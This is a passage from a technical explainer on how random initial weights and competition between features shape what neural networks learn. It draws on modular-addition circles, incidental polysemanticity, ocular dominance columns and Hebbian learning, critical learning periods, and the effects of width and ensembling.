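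Changing the initial signals gives stronger evidence. When Ding and colleagues made one arbitrary frequency much larger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much smaller, it rarely did. In another test, they reduced all but two frequencies almost to zero. The larger of the two always survived. The smaller survived more often the closer it was in size to the larger, but one of the nearly absent frequencies sometimes recovered instead. A large initial signal thus causes a circle to survive, but a circle with a tiny initial signal can survive too.

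The number of surviving circles depends on the settings as well as on chance. It rose as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding from 16 to 128 numbers per integer, and it generally fell with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network did not learn to add pairs outside its training set.

The circles also complement one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three the loss was close to zero. In separate experiments, they trained networks from embeddings that contained only some of the frequencies. A network that started with only the strongest frequency regained others and ended with four. One that started with the two strongest from an earlier run learned the task well with just those two, but networks that started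 with two random frequencies had difficulty learning it and ended with at least three. A network that has one circle therefore still needs others, whereas in the model with two redundant features, learning one removes the need for the other.

Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the signals with Lotka–Volterra equations. These fitted the measured growth rates closely, but they had too many free coefficients and the trajectories calculated from them became unstable. A linear system, d**x**/d*t* = A**x** + **b**, reproduced the first 1,000 steps well even when most of its coefficients were zero. Its coefficients linked some circles that helped each other grow and some that held each other back.

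The linear equations do not explain why different runs keep different circles. A stable linear system with fixed coefficients moves towards the same point from every start, so it cannot produce two outcomes like +√*m* and −√*m*. Ding and colleagues fitted coefficients to individual runs, so different coefficients can account for different outcomes. The fits describe how the signals changed, but they don't show that the circles exclude one another as species do.

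### Races inside single neurons

Later work studied competition within single neurons rather than across the whole network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 23, using every possible pair of integers. Each neuron ended up with one main frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

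At the start, a neuron's weights contain every frequency by chance. For each frequency, let *a* be its size in the neuron's input weights, *b* its size in the output weights, and *D* the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. For small initial weights and a neuron that squares its input, He and colleagues derived the approximate equations

*a*′ = 2*pab* cos *D*

*b*′ = *pa*² cos *D*,

where *p* is the number of integers. Training also reduces *D*, which speeds up growth. No other frequency appears in these equations, so at this stage the frequencies race without slowing one another down. When *D* is near zero and *a*² = 2*b*², *b* grows at the rate 2*pb*², the same law as in the three-layer model, where a small lead became winner-take-all.

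He et al. proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal sizes, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably dominates. The proof applies only to early training and to neurons that square their input. In a separate experiment with ReLU neurons and strong weight decay, the network first memorized its training pairs while one frequency in each neuron grew larger than the others. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies, and accuracy on new pairs rose.

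In a wide network, randomness therefore determines which neuron carries a frequency rather than whether the network has it. If 512 neurons each picked one of 11 frequencies at random, any given frequency would have about a 6 in 10²² chance of being missing. With 20 neurons, the chance would be about 15%. Width does not fully explain why the networks of Ding and colleagues kept so few frequencies, because they also had trainable embeddings, an extra hidden layer and a different training set.

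How many neurons take part seems to depend more on the training method than on the seed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over 256 hidden neurons. With Adam and ordinary weight decay, the spread was equivalent to about 154 neurons contributing equally. With gradients of the same size for every neuron, this number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number varied little between seeds, and all the networks still added angles on circles.

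The neurons were almost equally involved when the network first fitted its training data. Late in training, but before accuracy on new pairs rose, involvement became concentrated in fewer neurons. In Sager and colleagues' explanation, a neuron fades when its gradient is too small to counteract weight decay. The training method therefore strongly affects how many neurons fade, but chance can still influence which ones do.

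### Winner-take-most neurons

Neurons can also divide the patterns within a single class. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026), generated noisy inputs from 30 hidden patterns, grouped the patterns into two classes, and gave the network only the class labels. During training, the neurons with the most influence on the output came to respond more strongly to the patterns of one class that already activated them strongly, and more weakly to other patterns of that class. Some neurons ended up separating patterns within a class more sharply than they separated the classes.

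In the experiments, this behaviour required more than one hidden neuron, enough noise in the data and a nonlinear activation function. If any one of these was missing, the neurons separated only the two classes, and accuracy was about 80%.

Peiffer and colleagues suggest that noisy examples resembling the other class cause the effect. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, these examples dominate the gradient and reduce a neuron's responses. The neuron's response to a pattern that strongly activates it can persist, because many examples of that pattern still contribute to the gradient. With ReLU units, examples that do not activate the neuron contribute nothing to its gradient, so its response to a weak pattern gets weaker still. Other neurons have to classify the patterns this one stops responding to, which would explain why a single neuron does not show the effect. The initial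 random responses determine which patterns each neuron comes to respond to most. The study used one type of artificial data, so its three conditions may not be the right ones for other networks.

### Two features in one neuron

Random initial weights can also cause one neuron to represent two unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and usually attribute polysemanticity to a network having fewer neurons than features. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, shows that it can happen even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

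The report studies a network that passes its input through a layer of hidden neurons, with at least one neuron per feature, and uses the same weights to reconstruct the input. Each training input contains exactly one feature. Let *w*ₖ be the weight between that feature and neuron *k*, and λ the strength of a penalty on the neurons' activity. Ignoring the other features and constant factors, the weight changes at the rate

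d*w*ₖ/d*t* = (1 − Σⱼ*w*ⱼ²)*w*ₖ − λ sign(*w*ₖ).

With one neuron and no penalty, the equation reduces to d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³. With several neurons and no penalty, all the weights for a feature grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each weight, regardless of size. Small weights therefore shrink to zero while larger ones grow, until a single neuron represents the feature.

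The neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it. If one neuron has the largest initial weight for two features and those weights have the same sign, each feature interferes with the reconstruction of the other, and one or both weights soon drop to zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so the neuron can keep both features.

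The probability that two features have the same favoured neuron is one over the number of neurons, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs, so about five should collide. The half with opposite signs should leave two or three neurons with two features each. Simulations in the report matched this estimate fairly well. For collisions to be unlikely, the number of neurons would have to be about the square of the number of features, or 10,000 in this example.

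A reader objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together in the training data. If two features did appear together, a neuron that served both would cause errors, and the reader expected such neurons to become much rarer or disappear. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needs testing. They also acknowledge that few networks use an activity penalty like theirs.

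One proposed way to separate two features that share a neuron is to copy the neuron after training, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little random noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Each copy might then take over one of the features. Without the noise, the copies would receive identical gradients and remain identical.

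## Ocular dominance and competitive Hebbian learning

The left and right eyes give the brain two almost interchangeable inputs. Signals from both travel through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex. In cats, monkeys and humans, they arrive in separate, alternating patches called ocular dominance columns. The columns in macaques look like zebra stripes when viewed from above, each roughly 0.4 mm wide.

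In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that sewing one of a kitten's eyelids shut for its first months left that eye nearly unable to drive the cortex, even after they reopened it. They later found that the share of cortical cells responding to the closed eye fell from 85% to about 7%. Kittens were sensitive to eye closure only during a window early in life, called a critical period. Their sensitivity was highest from the fourth week until sometime between the sixth and eighth weeks, and it disappeared by about the end of the third month.

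Hubel, Wiesel and LeVay (1977) used a radioactive tracer that travels from the eye to the cortex to map the damage from closing one eye early in life, in *Plasticity of Ocular Dominance Columns in Monkey Striate Cortex*. The open eye's stripes were wider than normal and the closed eye's were narrower, but the combined width of a pair was unchanged.

Disuse alone cannot explain why a closed eye loses connections. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) recount in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* that closing one eye affected kittens more than closing both. In 1972, Guillery closed one eye and damaged a small part of the open eye's retina. The closed eye kept its connections in the region the damaged patch would have served. An eye therefore loses connections mainly where the other eye is active.

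### Why Hebb's rule needs a limit

In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells gets stronger when the first cell repeatedly helps to make the second one fire. In the simplest mathematical version, a cell receives inputs *x*ᵢ through connections (synapses) of strength *w*ᵢ, and its output *y* is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Each weight grows at the rate *yx*ᵢ. Averaged over many inputs, this gives

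d**w**/d*t* = C**w**,

where the entry of C for two inputs is the average of their product. Larger weights produce a larger output, which makes the weights grow faster still. Supervised learning slows down as the error shrinks, but Hebb's rule has no target and no error, so nothing stops the growth.

For two eyes whose signals have equal variance 1 and correlation *c*, the equations are

d*w*_L/d*t* = *w*_L + *cw*_R

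d*w*_R/d*t* = *cw*_L + *w*_R.

Adding and subtracting the equations for the two eyes' weights shows that the sum of the weights grows at the rate 1 + *c* and the difference at the rate 1 − *c*. Both eyes usually see the same scene, so *c* is normally positive and the sum grows faster.

Suppose *c* = 0.5 and the weights start at 0.51 and 0.49. After five time units, the sum has grown from 1 to about 1,808 and the difference from 0.02 to 0.24. Both weights are now about 904, and the left eye's lead has fallen from 4% to 0.03%. Hebb's rule alone therefore shrinks the relative difference between the eyes while both weights grow without limit.

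### Subtractive and multiplicative limits

One remedy is to keep the total weight at 1, as if the synapses shared a limited supply of some material. The weight from one eye can then grow only as much as the weight from the other shrinks. The outcome depends on how the cell enforces the limit.

Subtractive normalization takes the same amount from both weights, which stops the sum from growing but leaves the difference growing at the rate 1 − *c*. Multiplicative normalization shrinks both weights by the same percentage. To hold the sum constant, it must shrink them at the rate 1 + *c*. This shrinks their difference at the same rate, so the difference changes at the net rate (1 − *c*) − (1 + *c*) = −2*c*. For *c* = 0.5, the difference grows at the rate 0.5 under subtractive normalization and shrinks at the rate 1 under multiplicative normalization.

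| Time | Subtractive, small lead | Multiplicative, small lead | Multiplicative, large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In the subtractive column, weights cannot fall below zero. The left eye takes over completely after 7.8 time units. If *c* were 0.9, this would take 39. The eye with the initial lead wins, as in other cases of symmetry breaking from small differences.

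A multiplicative limit scales both weights by the same factor. This does not affect their ratio, which changes exactly as it would under Hebb's rule alone. One eye comes to dominate only if *c* is negative, meaning that one eye tends to be active when the other is not.

Miller and MacKay (1994) generalized this result to many synapses in *The Role of Constraints in Hebbian Learning*. Under multiplicative constraints, the weights settle into the pattern that grows fastest without a constraint, while subtractive constraints push almost every weight to its maximum or minimum. A course problem from Columbia University derives both kinds of constraint by treating Hebb's rule as gradient descent on an energy function. Keeping the sum of the weights fixed during the descent gives the subtractive rule, and keeping the sum of their squares fixed gives a multiplicative one.

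The contrast depends on linear growth. *An Analysis of Synaptic Normalization in a General Class of Hebbian Models* disputes the common belief that multiplicative normalization can never separate positively correlated inputs, and offers a model based on neurotrophic factors (proteins that support nerve cells) as a counterexample. In the two-eye model, separation becomes possible if each weight's growth is also proportional to its own size. The logarithm of *w*_L/*w*_R then changes at the rate (1 − *c*)(*w*_L − *w*_R), so any lead grows even under a multiplicative limit, much as it does in a deep network.

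A closed eye loses to an open one under both the subtractive and the multiplicative limit, so eye closure does not show which limit the brain uses. Suppose the closed left eye sends only weak noise, with variance 0.1 and no correlation with the right eye. Under the subtractive limit, the left weight falls whenever 0.1*w*_L is less than *w*_R, which is true even if the left eye starts with 90% of the total weight. If both eyes send such noise, the difference between the weights grows at a rate of only 0.1 under the subtractive limit, which fits the milder effect of closing both eyes. Normal columns are more informative, because a linear model with a multiplicative limit would not produce them from positively correlated eyes.

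### From single cells to stripes

A one-cell model explains why one eye might come to dominate a cell but not why neighbouring cells favour the same eye. Miller, Keller and Stryker (1989) added neighbouring cells in *Ocular Dominance Column Development*. In their model, each thalamic input reaches a patch of cortex, inputs from the same eye are more correlated than inputs from different eyes, and each cortical cell's total synaptic strength is fixed. Cortical cells also excite or inhibit one another, depending on the distance between them.

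A simplified version with a row of cells shows where the stripes come from. Each cell has one synapse from each eye, excites its immediate neighbours at half strength and inhibits the cells two places away at half strength. Let *D* be the difference between the two eyes' weights at each cell. A wave in *D* with frequency *k* grows at the rate

(1 − *c*)(1 + cos *k* − cos 2*k*).

The second factor is 1 when the same eye leads everywhere and −1 when the leading eye changes at every cell. It peaks at about 2.1 for a wave that repeats every 4.8 cells, so stripes about 2.4 cells wide grow fastest. The random initial weights determine where each stripe lies, and therefore which eye a given cell favours, but the interactions between cells determine how wide the stripes are.

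Simulations of the full model also reproduced the effects of closing one eye, including a critical period.

### Other sources of competition

In *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity*, Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982) proposed a learning rule that does not need a fixed total synaptic weight. In a common form of this BCM rule, each weight changes at the rate *y*(*y* − θ)*x*ᵢ. Active synapses get stronger when the output *y* is above the threshold θ and weaker when it is below. The threshold follows the average of *y*², so it rises faster than the output and prevents runaway growth.

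Suppose a cell receives two equally common patterns that share no inputs. If its responses are 1.01 and 0.99, the threshold is 1.0001, so the cell strengthens the synapses for the first pattern and weakens those for the second. The responses eventually reach 2 and 0. The competition is between patterns that arrive at different times, not between synapses, so both eyes' synapses can get stronger if their signals usually arrive together.

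Rumelhart and Zipser's *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (1985) makes whole units compete. For each input, only the unit with the largest response learns. It takes a fraction of each of its weights, say 10%, and redistributes it to the active inputs, so the weights still add up to 1. A unit that wins an input is then more likely to win similar ones. In one experiment, the inputs were pairs of neighbouring points on a 4 × 4 grid, and two units came to divide the grid into halves. Left–right and top–bottom divisions are equally good, so the initial weights and the order of the inputs determine which one emerges. A unit that never wins never learns, so Rumelhart and Zipser also considered letting losing units learn slowly.

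In *The Role of Weight Normalization in Competitive Learning*, Goodhill and Barrow (1994) compared limiting a network's weights by division and by subtraction. Division made the units spread out to represent typical inputs evenly, while subtraction moved their weights towards the axes of the input space, so they represented extreme inputs.

### Columns that form before sight

Crair, Gillespie and Stryker (1998) report in *The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns* that cats had maps of ocular dominance by two weeks of age, about a week after cats first open their eyes. Until nearly three weeks of age, the maps developed in the same way whether or not the eyes were open, which suggests that visual experience does not create the columns. One eye dominated at first, and the other needed visual experience before its responses became strong. Crair and colleagues considered this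 strengthening unlikely to be strictly Hebbian, since a simple Hebbian rule would favour the eye that already dominated.

These findings rule out pattern vision, but not neural activity, as the cause of the initial maps. Before the eyes open, each retina produces spontaneous waves of activity. These waves could make inputs from one eye more correlated with each other than with inputs from the other eye, which is all that the model of Miller, Keller and Stryker requires.

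*Development of Ocular Dominance Columns in the Absence of Retinal Input* (Crowley and Katz, 1999) is harder to reconcile with the model. Crowley and Katz removed the eyes of young ferrets, and the connections from the thalamus still formed separate patches. Either spontaneous activity in the thalamus or molecular labels that differ between the two eyes' pathways might have guided them. In the two-eye model, such labels would give one eye a built-in lead at each position, so the layout would not depend on chance. The evidence for the activity-driven account is therefore stronger for how the columns change during the critical period than for how they first form.

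### Competing for weight or for error

Features in a supervised network compete because they share an error, not because they share a fixed total weight. In the simplest case, the two kinds of competition have opposite effects. Suppose a linear neuron receives the same two inputs and learns by gradient descent on squared error, with a target whose correlation with each input is *b*. Its weights change at the rates

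d*w*_L/d*t* = *b* − *w*_L − *cw*_R

d*w*_R/d*t* = *b* − *cw*_L − *w*_R.

The matrix C now has a minus sign, so the difference between the weights shrinks at the rate 1 − *c* instead of growing. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, both weights approach 0.67. If the inputs are identical (*c* = 1), the difference never changes, as in the linear model of gradient starvation. A Hebbian neuron's larger weights can grow faster without the hidden layer that a supervised network needs, because the neuron's own output drives learning.

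Training on a shared error also keeps adjusting the weight of any input that adds information. A Hebbian neuron with subtractive normalization can still reduce such an input's weight to zero, because its learning rule doesn't measure whether the input is useful.

Both kinds of competition appear in some form in supervised training. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same percentage, like a multiplicative limit. The activity penalty in *Incidental polysemanticity* acts like a subtractive limit.

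### Critical periods in image networks

Early training can have lasting effects on artificial networks, even though they do not age. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract. They took the 32-pixel-wide photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, shrank them to 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroyed fine detail. They trained an image network on these blurred pictures for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data), then switched to sharp pictures for another 160 epochs.

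If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30 and was small or absent when the blur began late in training.

The lasting harm also depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect, and replacing every picture with random noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learns to do without fine detail when the pictures are blurred, whereas it learns nothing about real pictures from noise.

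Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, rose early in training and later fell, and the harm done by blur followed a similar curve. In a network trained only on sharp pictures, Fisher information was concentrated in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, it was concentrated in the top layers and stayed there after the network switched to sharp pictures.

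Achille and colleagues used settings that made recovery difficult, although they describe the damage as impossible to overcome with any amount of further training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was about 5% of its initial value. They also found a critical period with a constant rate, but that rate was 0.001, compared with 0.05 at the start of the main experiment.

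Pawlak (2025) tested this explanation in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. He reproduced the loss of accuracy in a different network, then reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when training switched to sharp pictures. The loss almost disappeared, and higher restart rates gave better recovery. In his setting, the lasting damage therefore came largely from weight updates that were too small to undo early learning.

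Pawlak also found that a network can have a critical period without seeing any distorted pictures. Training first on only 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures reduced final accuracy more than the blur did. This resembles primacy bias in reinforcement learning, where an agent relies too heavily on its first experiences. Resetting the learning rate completely removed this drop in accuracy. When Pawlak distorted only some classes of picture, overall accuracy could stay high even though the network mistook clean classes for those it had first seen distorted. He suggests that a reset may work less well in such cases.

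Blur may also have benefits that accuracy on sharp test pictures doesn't measure. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) points out that human infants also begin with blurry vision, which encourages the brain to combine information over larger areas and form more robust representations of objects. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to detect when a critical period ends, so that computation-heavy training techniques can stop there.

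### Two eyes in an artificial network

A closer parallel to eye closure needs two inputs. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) fed the left and right halves of each image into separate streams that merged later in the network. The halves were equally informative, so any final imbalance had to come from the experiment. They first trained with the right half blurred, then for 180 epochs on sharp images.

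To see what each unit in the last hidden layer had learned, they held one half of the picture fixed, varied the other and measured how much the unit's response changed. After normal training, the units responded about equally to both halves. After a long enough period of blur, they responded only to the left half. Accuracy fell less sharply, because the left half alone was often enough to classify the picture.

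A second experiment imitated strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes. Both halves were sharp, but at first they came from different pictures, and the network had to name one of the two at random. After the halves matched, each unit still responded to only one half. Neurons in monkeys with strabismus show a similar split. In a transformer that classified actions from two video frames, initially mismatched frames reduced final accuracy by up to 20%. Early mismatches had much less effect if the transformer first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames, which encouraged it to combine the two frames.

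Kleinman and colleagues then removed the nonlinear operations to test whether critical periods depend on details such as units that stop responding. They trained a linear network with two parallel pathways, each four layers deep, and blocked learning in pathway B for 150 epochs. When the block came at the start, pathway A learned every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned. A block late in training had almost no effect.

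The equations are essentially those of the two-feature model, with one chain of weights per pathway. Suppose both chains start at 0.01 and one of them pauses for the first 5% of the time the network needs to learn. The final split is about 0.51 to 0.49 with one layer and about 0.6 to 0.4 with two, while with three the paused chain ends with less than 0.01. A pause after the error has disappeared changes nothing, because both chains have stopped learning. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise attributes these critical periods to winner-take-all dynamics, in which one half of the network compensates for a deliberate defect in the other.

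Kleinman and colleagues also imitated Guillery's experiment by preventing pathway A from learning one feature while they temporarily blocked pathway B. Pathway B later learned that feature and no others.

In these two-pathway networks, the early block changed where the features were but not the function they computed. Early training can also change the function, as a second task shows. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known entries. It first trained on a table made of ten independent patterns, then on one made of five. Long training on the first table led to larger errors on the missing entries of the second when the network had two or three layers, but made no difference when it had one.

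The network could fit the known entries of the second table using patterns left over from the first, so training had little error left with which to remove those patterns. With 3,000 or more known entries, the leftover patterns no longer fitted well enough, and the network recovered completely. The effect was similar across different random initial weights, so the order of the two tables caused it.

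## When a predictive advantage outweighs initialization noise

In real data, one of two features usually predicts a little better than the other, but the random initial weights may favour the less predictive one. In the two-feature model, depth determines how these advantages compare.

### Strength against a head start

With two layers, the logarithm of each pathway weight *u*ᵢ rises by 2*s*ᵢ*T*, where *T* is the shared error added up over training. Write the starting values as *u*ᵢ(0) = ε e^(*x*ᵢ), so that ε is the typical starting size and *x*ᵢ is feature *i*'s random deviation from it. To reach 1, the logarithm has to rise by ln(1/ε) − *x*ᵢ. Feature 1 gets there first if

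(*s*₁ − *s*₂) ln(1/ε) > *s*₁*x*₂ − *s*₂*x*₁.

The left-hand side is the strength advantage multiplied by the distance both features have to grow, and the right-hand side is the rival's head start. Shrinking all the initial weights by the same factor increases the distance but leaves the head start unchanged, so with small enough initial weights, the stronger feature wins even if its advantage is tiny.

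With three layers and small initial weights, the feature with the larger product *s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(0) takes nearly all the weight. For any depth of three or more, the same reasoning shows that feature 1 wins if

*s*₁*a*₁(0)^(*L*−2) > *s*₂*a*₂(0)^(*L*−2).

Halving both initial weights now multiplies both sides by the same number, so it cannot change which feature wins. The next table gives the head start in each weight that would cancel a 5% strength advantage, for two starting sizes of the stronger feature's pathway.

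| Layers | Pathway starts at 10⁻⁴ | Pathway starts at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The criterion for deeper chains also appears in a problem unrelated to neural networks. A tensor is a table of numbers with *k* indices, where a matrix has two. Power iteration is a method for finding a tensor's hidden components by repeatedly multiplying a vector into it and rescaling the result. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) proves that, for *k* = 3 and perpendicular components, the iteration converges to the component whose strength times its initial overlap with the vector is largest.

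Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, extend this to higher-order tensors and to components buried in random noise. For a tensor of order *k*, the iteration converges to the component with the largest value of strength × overlap^(*k*−2), where overlap is measured with the starting vector, provided that this value is well above 1. For a matrix the exponent is zero, so the criterion doesn't depend on the starting vector. A random starting vector in 10,000 dimensions overlaps with any given component by about 0.01, so for the iteration to find a component, its strength must be well above 100 in a third-order tensor and well above 10,000 in a fourth-order tensor.

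### How often the stronger feature wins

To turn the two-layer criterion into a probability, suppose that each pathway weight is the sum, over *n* hidden units, of an input weight times an output weight, all drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. The growing part of this sum is then a sum of *n* squared random numbers, and its standard deviation across runs is about √(2/*n*) of its mean. The standard deviation of *x*ᵢ is therefore about 0.45 for 10 units and 0.14 for 100.

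Suppose feature 1 is 5% stronger than feature 2 (*s*₁ = 1.05, *s*₂ = 1) and ε is 0.0001. The left-hand side of the criterion is then 0.05 × 9.21 = 0.46. The right-hand side has mean zero and standard deviation √(1.05² + 1) × √(2/*n*), which is 0.65 for 10 units and 0.21 for 100. If the right-hand side is normally distributed, the stronger feature wins in about 76% of runs with 10 units and 99% with 100.

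Reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ raises the figure for 10 units to 92%. Call two features nearly tied if the stronger one loses at least one run in 20. With ε = 0.0001, features are nearly tied when their strengths are within about 12% of each other for 10 units and within 3.6% for 100 units.

The calculation rests on several approximations:

- It treats *x*₁ and *x*₂ as independent and normal. Using the exact variance of the logarithm gives about 75% instead of 76% for 10 units.
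- It asks which feature would reach 1 first, ignoring the error that the other has already removed. Counting the runs in which feature 1 ends with the larger pathway weight gives 74% and 98%.
- It assumes very small training steps on the full dataset, so data order plays no part.
- It gives each feature its own units. In an ordinary linear layer both features share the units' output weights, and with small initial weights their pathway weights would end in roughly the ratio 1.05 to 1 in every run.

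The last assumption matters most. The percentages apply better to a network with a separate input stream for each feature than to one in which every unit receives both features.

At this depth, the winning feature also ends only moderately ahead of the other. Without noise, the pathway weights in the example end at 0.58 and 0.39. For the weaker feature to end near 0.1, ε would have to be about 10⁻²⁰.

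With three layers, adding units helps the stronger feature much less. Suppose that each feature has *n* separate chains, and that the three weights in a chain start at one shared value drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The chain with the largest starting value outgrows the rest, so the outcome depends on each feature's largest starting value rather than on a sum over its chains. A feature with a 5% strength advantage then wins in about 54% of runs with 10 chains, 58% with 100 and 68% with 10,000.

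### What width does

When the contributions of many units add up, a wide network can use both features in every run. If the features in the two-layer model are equally strong, a typical run with 10 units ends with a split of about 65 to 35 between them. With 100 units the split is about 55 to 45, and with 10,000 the shares differ by about one percentage point. Nearly tied features therefore produce a consistent mixture in a wide network, whereas in a narrow one the dominant feature would vary randomly between runs.

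Mean-field theory makes a similar prediction for more general networks. It describes a very wide layer by the distribution of its units' weights, which does not depend on the seed. Each unit behaves like an independent draw from this distribution. The output averages over the units, so it is the same in every run even though individual units differ.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide a network has to be to behave almost like much wider ones. They scaled the initial weights and learning rates with width using a rule called μP, which keeps wide networks in the rich regime, and mostly used each training example only once. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, 128 channels per layer were enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image dataset, required about 512 channels,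 and transformers trained on the text collection Wikitext-103 required widths of around 4,000.

Wide networks agreed on individual test examples as well as on average loss. The output variance due to the initial weights was inversely proportional to width, as is the variance of the deviations in the two-layer model. On harder tasks, narrow networks diverged from wide ones as training went on, so the width needed for agreement increased with training time.

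Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes most of the variation between seeds, but Vyas and colleagues found that these averages still did worse than one wide network. They call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. Because a small network can differ from a large one in the same way for every seed, a feature preference measured over many small runs may not carry over to a larger model.

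Agreement between networks weakened when training reused the same 200,000 images many times. Differences on the training set persisted even at the largest widths, although differences on test data tended to zero. The experiments compared predictions on ordinary test examples, and two networks could agree closely on these but still differ on rare inputs where two features point to different answers.

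### A lottery that survives extra width

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, prove that the random seed still decides which feature one kind of network learns, even when the network has many units. Every class in their data has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. Most images contain both, but a small fraction μ mainly show one. The network has one hidden layer, and its activation function grows as the fourth power of the input when the input is small.

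For almost every class, the network learns only one of the two features. Once it has learned wheels, for example, gradient starvation leaves too little gradient for it to learn headlights, so it memorizes the training images without visible wheels by fitting their noise. It reaches 100% training accuracy but misclassifies new images that show only the feature it missed, which make up about μ/2 of all new images.

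The initial weights can reverse the order in which the network learns two features, even when one is consistently stronger in the data. This happens because, with the fourth power, a unit's response to a feature initially grows in proportion to the cube of its current size while it is small, as in a chain of four layers. The unit with the largest initial response therefore has an outsized advantage. The theorem covers widths up to the number of classes, so it does not conflict with the close agreement that Vyas and colleagues found in wide networks.

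Test accuracy doesn't show which feature a network happened to learn for each class, because the test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ whichever features it learns. Averaging several independently trained networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ, because together they have learned both features of every class.

The behavior of image networks fits the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks of a standard 34-layer design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their mean accuracy was 71.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.43 percentage points, but averaging their outputs gave 76.9%. Heat maps of car images indicated that different networks relied on different parts of the car.

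Extra width changed the benefit of averaging only slightly. Averaging ten 28-layer networks reduced the error by 20%, from 23.6% to 18.9%. Averaging ten networks of the same design but five times as wide reduced the error by 17%, from 18.5% to 15.3%. These networks went through their data 140 times, which may be one reason they differed more from one another than the networks of Vyas and colleagues did. A gain from averaging is only indirect evidence that two networks use different features.

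An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is relevant to whether a larger population of units will cover both features. They added the outputs of ten of the narrower 28-layer networks and trained the sum as one model. Its accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 76.4% for a single network and 81.1% when the outputs of ten separately trained networks were averaged. The joint model probably did worse because its ten parts shared one error, while each separately trained network had its own.

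### Noise in the weights and noise in the data

Like the initial weights, a finite training set slightly favours one of two equally good features by chance. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) calculates the two effects separately in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by estimating, for each noisy example, the direction that leads to more probable data. In the linear version, this estimate is a matrix multiplied by the example. If the data look the same after any rotation, the correct matrix does too. Vastola and Rajan measure how much the learned matrix changes under a random rotation. They show that the average of this symmetry error is the sum of three terms:

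- Initialization error comes from the random initial matrix.
- Finite-sample error arises because the average matrix learned from a limited sample need not have the symmetry of the full distribution.
- Target noise arises because the model never sees the correct direction, only a noisy substitute that is right on average.

With unlimited data, only initialization error occurs, and it shrinks exponentially during training. With a finite sample of *N* examples in *D* dimensions, a fraction 1 − *N*/*D* of the initialization error never disappears if *N* is smaller than *D* and there is no weight decay. This is because some directions in input space have no examples, so training never changes the weights along them. With 100 dimensions and 50 examples, half of the initialization error remains. Weight decay erases this remainder, given enough time.

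If the number of examples *N* is larger than the number of dimensions *D*, long training without weight decay removes both initialization error and finite-sample error. The error from target noise remains, and is proportional to (*D*/*N*)/(1 − *D*/*N*). For 100 dimensions, this factor is 1 with 200 examples, 0.11 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

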